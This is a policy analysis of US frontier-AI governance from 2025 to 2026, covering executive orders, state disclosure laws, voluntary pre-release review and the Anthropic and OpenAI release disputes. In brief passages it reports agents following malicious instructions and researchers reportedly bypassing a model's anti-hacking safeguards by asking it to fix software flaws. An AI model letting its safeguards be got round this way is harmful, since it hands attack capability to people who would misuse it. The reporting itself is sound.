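President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148, which cancelled more than 70 of Biden's orders and memoranda, on subjects from vaccines to oil leases. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) opens with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules. It lists the order on AI in one line and gives no reason for revoking it.

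### Two orders, three days apart

Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order, according to the notes to the federal code reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. People often credit the revocation to a second order, Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January. The mistake is understandable because the text of that order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says near the top that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", though a later section refers to Biden's order as already revoked. Trump made the same mistake in another order in December 2025, when he wrote that he had acted "pursuant to" Executive Order 14179.

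The first of the two orders ended Biden's instructions, but revoking an order does not cancel what officials have already done under it. Trump therefore told two of his policy directors to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate. In the second order, he gave the AI part of this work to three other advisers. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", as far as the law allowed.

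That last condition protects finished regulations, which stay in force until an agency repeals them by the proper procedure. For example, Biden had told the Department of Homeland Security to continue rewriting the rules for H-1B visas, which many foreign AI specialists use. The new rules took effect on 17 January 2025, and the revocation three days later left them in place.

### What ended

The reporting duty had no such protection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had collected reports through a survey and had only proposed a permanent rule. Once the order was revoked on 20 January, BIS was no longer instructed to collect reports and had no final regulation to enforce.

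Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is still law, so BIS could send AI developers another questionnaire without a new act of Congress. The revocation ended the president's order to do so regularly.

The Commerce Department also does not appear to have finished a rule, proposed in January 2024, that would make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The proposal relied partly on Trump's own order of January 2021, which he did not revoke. In November 2026 the department addressed a related problem with an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

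### What officials rewrote

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The new versions came out in early April 2025, shortly after the deadline. The White House (2025) presented them as part of removing barriers to American leadership.

Much of the old structure remained, though the separate requirements on discrimination were dropped. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to test "high-impact" systems before using them, assess their effects and provide human oversight. A 2020 law required the Office of Management and Budget to guide agencies on AI, so any administration would have had to issue a memorandum of this kind.

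### What continued under another name

The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, said people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security for far too long. But CAISI stayed within NIST and kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks through voluntary agreements with their developers.

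CAISI's emphasis did shift, as it was now expected to look for dangers in foreign models and defend American companies against foreign regulation. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models.

The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlasted the administration that signed them, but their limits remained. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

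NIST's documents survived too. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote because of the order, is still available. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Trump had requested in Executive Order 14179, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, but did not tell it to withdraw the framework.

The wider search for regulatory obstacles that the AI Action Plan had promised began only in September 2025, when the White House science office issued a request for information, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

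### The reporting model moves to the states

California legislators began building on the order while it was in force. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, just over three months after Biden signed the order. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the order, if the computing also cost more than $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, but would not have required them to get a licence.

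Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection applies more strongly to SB 1047 than to the order, because the order required only reports.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold. Like Biden's order, the law covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to cross that threshold. It also counts fine-tuning and other later changes towards the total, which the order had left unclear. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights, which only the government would have seen under the order.

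In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, of July 2026, also relies on reporting but adds checks by independent auditors.

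| State measure | Taken from the order | Added |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The 10^26 line; no licence | A cost test, a bar on unreasonably dangerous releases, a means of shutting a model down, yearly audits |
| California SB 53 | The 10^26 line; disclosure instead of permission | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection, penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
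| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The 10^26 line; disclosure instead of permission | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office, penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure instead of permission | Independent audits |

Audits and whistleblower protection are two checks on the accuracy of companies' reports that the order lacked.

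SB 53 and RAISE also omit parts of the order. They set no lower threshold for biological models, do not require anyone to report the location of computing clusters, and do not require developers to tell officials about a training run before it begins.

State legislatures did not face Biden's legal limits and can generally license businesses. Yet in California and New York, even a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases failed to become law. This suggests that the president's lack of power was not the only reason American policy settled on disclosure. Governors also had to consider heavy industry opposition and the risk that companies would move elsewhere, so the outcome does not prove that disclosure works better.

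### Trump's order against state AI laws

The industry and its allies in Washington then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump turned to an executive order instead.

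He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different ones. It gave officials several tasks:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that forced companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. It also had to make the listed states ineligible for part of their federal broadband money.
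- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".
- Once the list was out, the Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The last task is surprising because Trump had ended the federal reporting duty eleven months earlier. White House advisers were also to draft legislation, which could not override lawful state rules on child safety, data centres, or states' own purchases and use of AI.

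Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains that Trump's order could not itself cancel a state law. Biden had faced the same problem with licensing. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Trump's officials could challenge a state law in court, but only if it violated a federal law or a constitutional principle.

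### A year of results

The task force started on time, on 9 January 2026, but most of the other work was late. The Commerce list, the broadband conditions and the trade commission's statement were all due on 11 March, and none had appeared by late April, according to *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026).

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft statement that treats a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act, as overridden where it conflicts with federal rules. The example was out of date because Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). No court had ruled by then on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. In late November, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) summed up the year's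 attempts to override state laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed statement, "none of them a statute".

The Justice Department folded the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November 2026, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body focuses mainly on foreign misuse, crime and fraud, though National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) confirms that it will also coordinate the department's civil lawsuits over AI.

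The threat to broadband money had more effect than the lawsuits. About $21 billion of that money remained after states had planned their networks. In Missouri, whose share was $900 million, legislators hesitated over a bill that would have ensured a person or company was always liable for harm caused by AI. Louisiana representatives withdrew or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House objected. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports both cases, along with an official's assurance that only a "handful" of laws were at risk.

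Legislators were reacting to a list that nobody had seen. The guidance on the remaining money was still missing on 30 September, when six senators from both parties were pressing for it in a letter described in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). Such a vague threat can discourage a state with a large grant at stake, even without a court's approval. But it did not stop Illinois, or Connecticut, which passed a broad AI law in 2026 despite the industry's request for a veto. California's SB 53 also stayed in force.

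### Orders, regulations and statutes

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. Biden's last AI order, on data centres, survived that first round of revocations, but Trump cancelled it six months later.

A finished regulation is harder to remove. The agency usually has to propose the change, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration had scrapped a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without adequately explaining why. If BIS had completed its reporting rule, Trump's officials might have needed months to undo it.

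Even if BIS had finished its rule, Congress could probably have cancelled it quickly under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities with the president's signature. In early 2025 the Act covered rules finished since roughly August 2024, and BIS did not publish its proposal until September. To finish the rule before that cutoff, the bureau would have had to start soon after its first survey in January 2024.

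Statutes generally last longest. Biden and Trump both took their definition of AI from the same 2020 law, which outlived the order, as did NIST's duty to maintain a risk framework. But statutes are not always permanent. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect, so Biden's order did more in practice despite its weaker legal form. Congress can also override state laws.

### Did the order last in practice?

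There is some truth in the claim that the order survived its revocation. The strongest evidence is that its threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model reappears in state laws. No scientific finding pointed to that exact figure, so a coincidence is very unlikely. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, also covers only developers that train models above that threshold. The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI and security resemble those in Biden's order.

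Other similarities are weaker evidence, because states could have taken the idea of published safety frameworks solely from the companies' July 2023 promises and earlier research proposals.

The reporting requirement, the one legal duty that Biden imposed on developers, did not survive. Much of what lasted had other support, such as the 2020 statute behind NIST's framework or the companies' willingness to have their models tested. The reporting requirement rested only on the president's instruction, so the Commerce Department no longer has a standing right to be told about large training runs that companies are still planning.

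Congress could restore such a right and make it last. In November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the change, according to Lau and colleagues, but Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, withdrew a Utah bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the coming session.

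## Why did the federal government return to pre-release review in 2026?

On 2 June 2026, less than 17 months after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed his own, in which he asked AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The main cause was Mythos, a model the AI company Anthropic had announced in April, which could find serious flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Criminals or a hostile state could use such a model to attack banks, hospitals and power grids.

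The new review was voluntary. But by the end of June, the Commerce Department had told Anthropic it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models, and OpenAI had limited a launch at the White House's request.

### From Mythos to a signed order

In April, Anthropic released Mythos only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By early June it was expanding this group from roughly 50 organizations to 200. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of argument inside the administration between officials worried about national security and others who feared that safety reviews would stifle innovation.

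Trump rejected a draft order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He did so because he feared such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Politico published the draft the next day, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model.

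The order Trump signed twelve days later cut this period to 30 days and kept much of the rest. Sacks now supported the order, calling the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had criticised Biden's order before Congress, thought the text had otherwise changed little.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

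The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review with three steps:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
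2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protection for trade secrets.
3. The developer and the government choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

A developer that declines pre-release review faces no penalty under the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if a major company stays out, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Mondaq adds that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered.

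Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many accounts wrongly put them before the public release, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and the story in Newsday.

Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. The government's access could begin on 1 September under the order, whereas under the version reported in the press it would begin on 2 October, after the partners had the model. The order's wording therefore gives officials a chance to influence who those partners are. It could also delay independent testers, if they count as partners.

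The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use the voluntary review as legal grounds for requiring a licence. The disclaimer does not remove powers that Congress has granted in other laws, and a later section expressly preserves each department's legal authority.

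### Two orders compared

| | Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Trump's Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A published compute threshold, 10^26 operations for most models | A classified test of cyber capabilities |
| Compulsion | Companies had to report | Companies choose whether to take part |
| What officials receive | Information, including results of the developer's own tests | Access to the model itself |
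| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Secrecy | Public rules, confidential reports | Classified threshold, unpublished framework |
| Risks covered | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and loss of human control | Cyber threats |
| Influence over early customers | None | Government helps choose them |

Trump's order corrects two weaknesses of Biden's. A capability test can catch a dangerous model that was trained with little compute, and officials who can use a model don't have to rely on what its developer chose to test. But the order is narrower in that it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had no special hacking ability. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release, so the order works poorly for models that a company keeps for its own use, such as the OpenAI research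 model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

Control also moved towards the security agencies. The order does not explicitly give a role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tested models under voluntary agreements. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was working on the order. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, so the agencies that check these models for dangers also want to use them.

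### A licence requirement for Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 was a related model that the company had recently released to the public with safeguards against hacking. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

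The export control also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, asking Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if officials applied this standard to every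 company.

This account comes from a company defending its product, and the government published no technical evidence for outsiders to check it against. Anthropic did accept government control in principle, saying officials should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Lutnick relied mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had often sent private letters of this kind about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

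Mayer Brown identifies two other departures from past practice. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority, but no court appears to have ruled before the dispute ended.

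The government relaxed the rule in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, writing that "a license is no longer required" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company failed to do so.

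### OpenAI waits two weeks

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public in late June. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

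The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, but could not explain how officials decided (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

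CAISI then tested the model, although the order did not mention CAISI, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

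A White House official denied that OpenAI had received clearance, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026).

Officials imposed one restriction and requested another while they were still writing the voluntary framework that was supposed to govern such cases.

### A framework kept private

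The administration presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, and the companies agreed to the arrangement. The White House decided not to publish the framework.

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House would not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

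The test questions should stay secret because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, but this does not justify hiding the procedure. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that AI companies often publish their results on dangerous capabilities without revealing the questions. His colleague Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, pointed out that most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance, so they may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

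Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy also favours the large companies that have read the rules, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This complaint is stronger than the one investors made about Biden's order, because start-ups could read that order's reporting threshold. On 9 September a coalition from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished the next day.

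On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a more public agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Neither executive order required an external auditor. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so the companies can withdraw without a legal penalty.

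### Is this licensing under another name?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that it is, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. Its argument is that the steps reinforce one another:

- The Commerce Department showed with Anthropic that it could force a leading model off the market.
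- Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a "voluntary" limit, knowing what had happened to its rival.
- OpenAI launched the model widely only after the government was satisfied.
- The August framework made such reviews permanent under rules that the public cannot read.

The think tank accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to one person holding this power without a law or court supervision. Officials could, for example, name only one political party a trusted partner before an election. The think tank also suspects that the administration singled out Anthropic, because the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". Nobody has proved that motive, and Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual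 basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services.

Supporters of the order point to its text. Chilson wrote that it "properly rejects" mandatory licensing, and he thought it might improve on the improvised dealings before it. He also warned that officials could use its lack of deadlines to pick winners and losers. Sacks said the review was meant only for models with a large jump in cyber capabilities, and that Trump would never let it become an approval system like the one for drugs. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

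Chilson and Sacks made these comments before the letter to Anthropic, so those comments don't address the think tank's argument about what officials did next. Ball had been more sceptical from the start and thought the order was creating the apparatus for a licensing regime.

The two June cases differed in law. Anthropic faced a real licence requirement backed by penalties, though it was legally doubtful and covered only foreign access. OpenAI's case fits the definition of de facto licensing much better, because no law required the company to wait, but it did, and gave up a launch plan it preferred. The White House official's denial is accurate about the law but doesn't explain why OpenAI would have accepted the delay if the decision had been entirely its own.

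However, one delayed launch does not yet amount to a system of required approval. The delay lasted 13 days, and OpenAI hoped that cooperation would lead to a wider release sooner. It is plausible that every frontier developer now needs approval in practice, but this is hard to test because the government does not publish which models it has reviewed or what it asked their developers to change.

### Would regular reports have prevented this?

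If Biden's reporting duty had survived, officials might have learned about Mythos while Anthropic was still planning to train it, provided that the training run exceeded 10^26 operations. They could then have started developing a cyber benchmark well before April. Instead, they were still designing the review process when the models it was meant for were already reaching customers.

Just Security also suggests that the Commerce Department may have no option except private letters to individual companies unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI.

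But lack of information was not the main problem in June. Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards, and OpenAI had shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a weakness in the safeguards had to be before the government should act. A company report could not have settled the disagreement without an agreed standard.

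Reports could even have led to more intervention. White House officials asked OpenAI to limit its launch after the company told them about its plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which collected the reports under Biden, also runs export controls, so companies would have reported to the agency best placed to restrict their models. A reporting duty would probably have made the government's response in 2026 earlier and better informed, but there is little reason to think it would have made officials less willing to intervene.

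Lutnick's terms for lifting the controls brought back a form of reporting. They require Anthropic to tell the government about malicious activity, but the requirement is part of a private agreement and applies only to Anthropic, instead of being a general rule.

### Bills in Congress

OpenAI responded to the June order by calling for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that the company had commercial as well as safety motives, since large American firms could afford such tests more easily than their cheaper Chinese competitors. Compulsory testing is milder than the licence Altman proposed in 2023, unless an agency can block a release because of the results.

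Members of Congress have proposed several ways to write the government's role into law. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, *The Great American AI Act*, would set rules on transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress regards the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the same problems. It wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided he discloses the decision and courts can review it. None of these bills appears to have become law.
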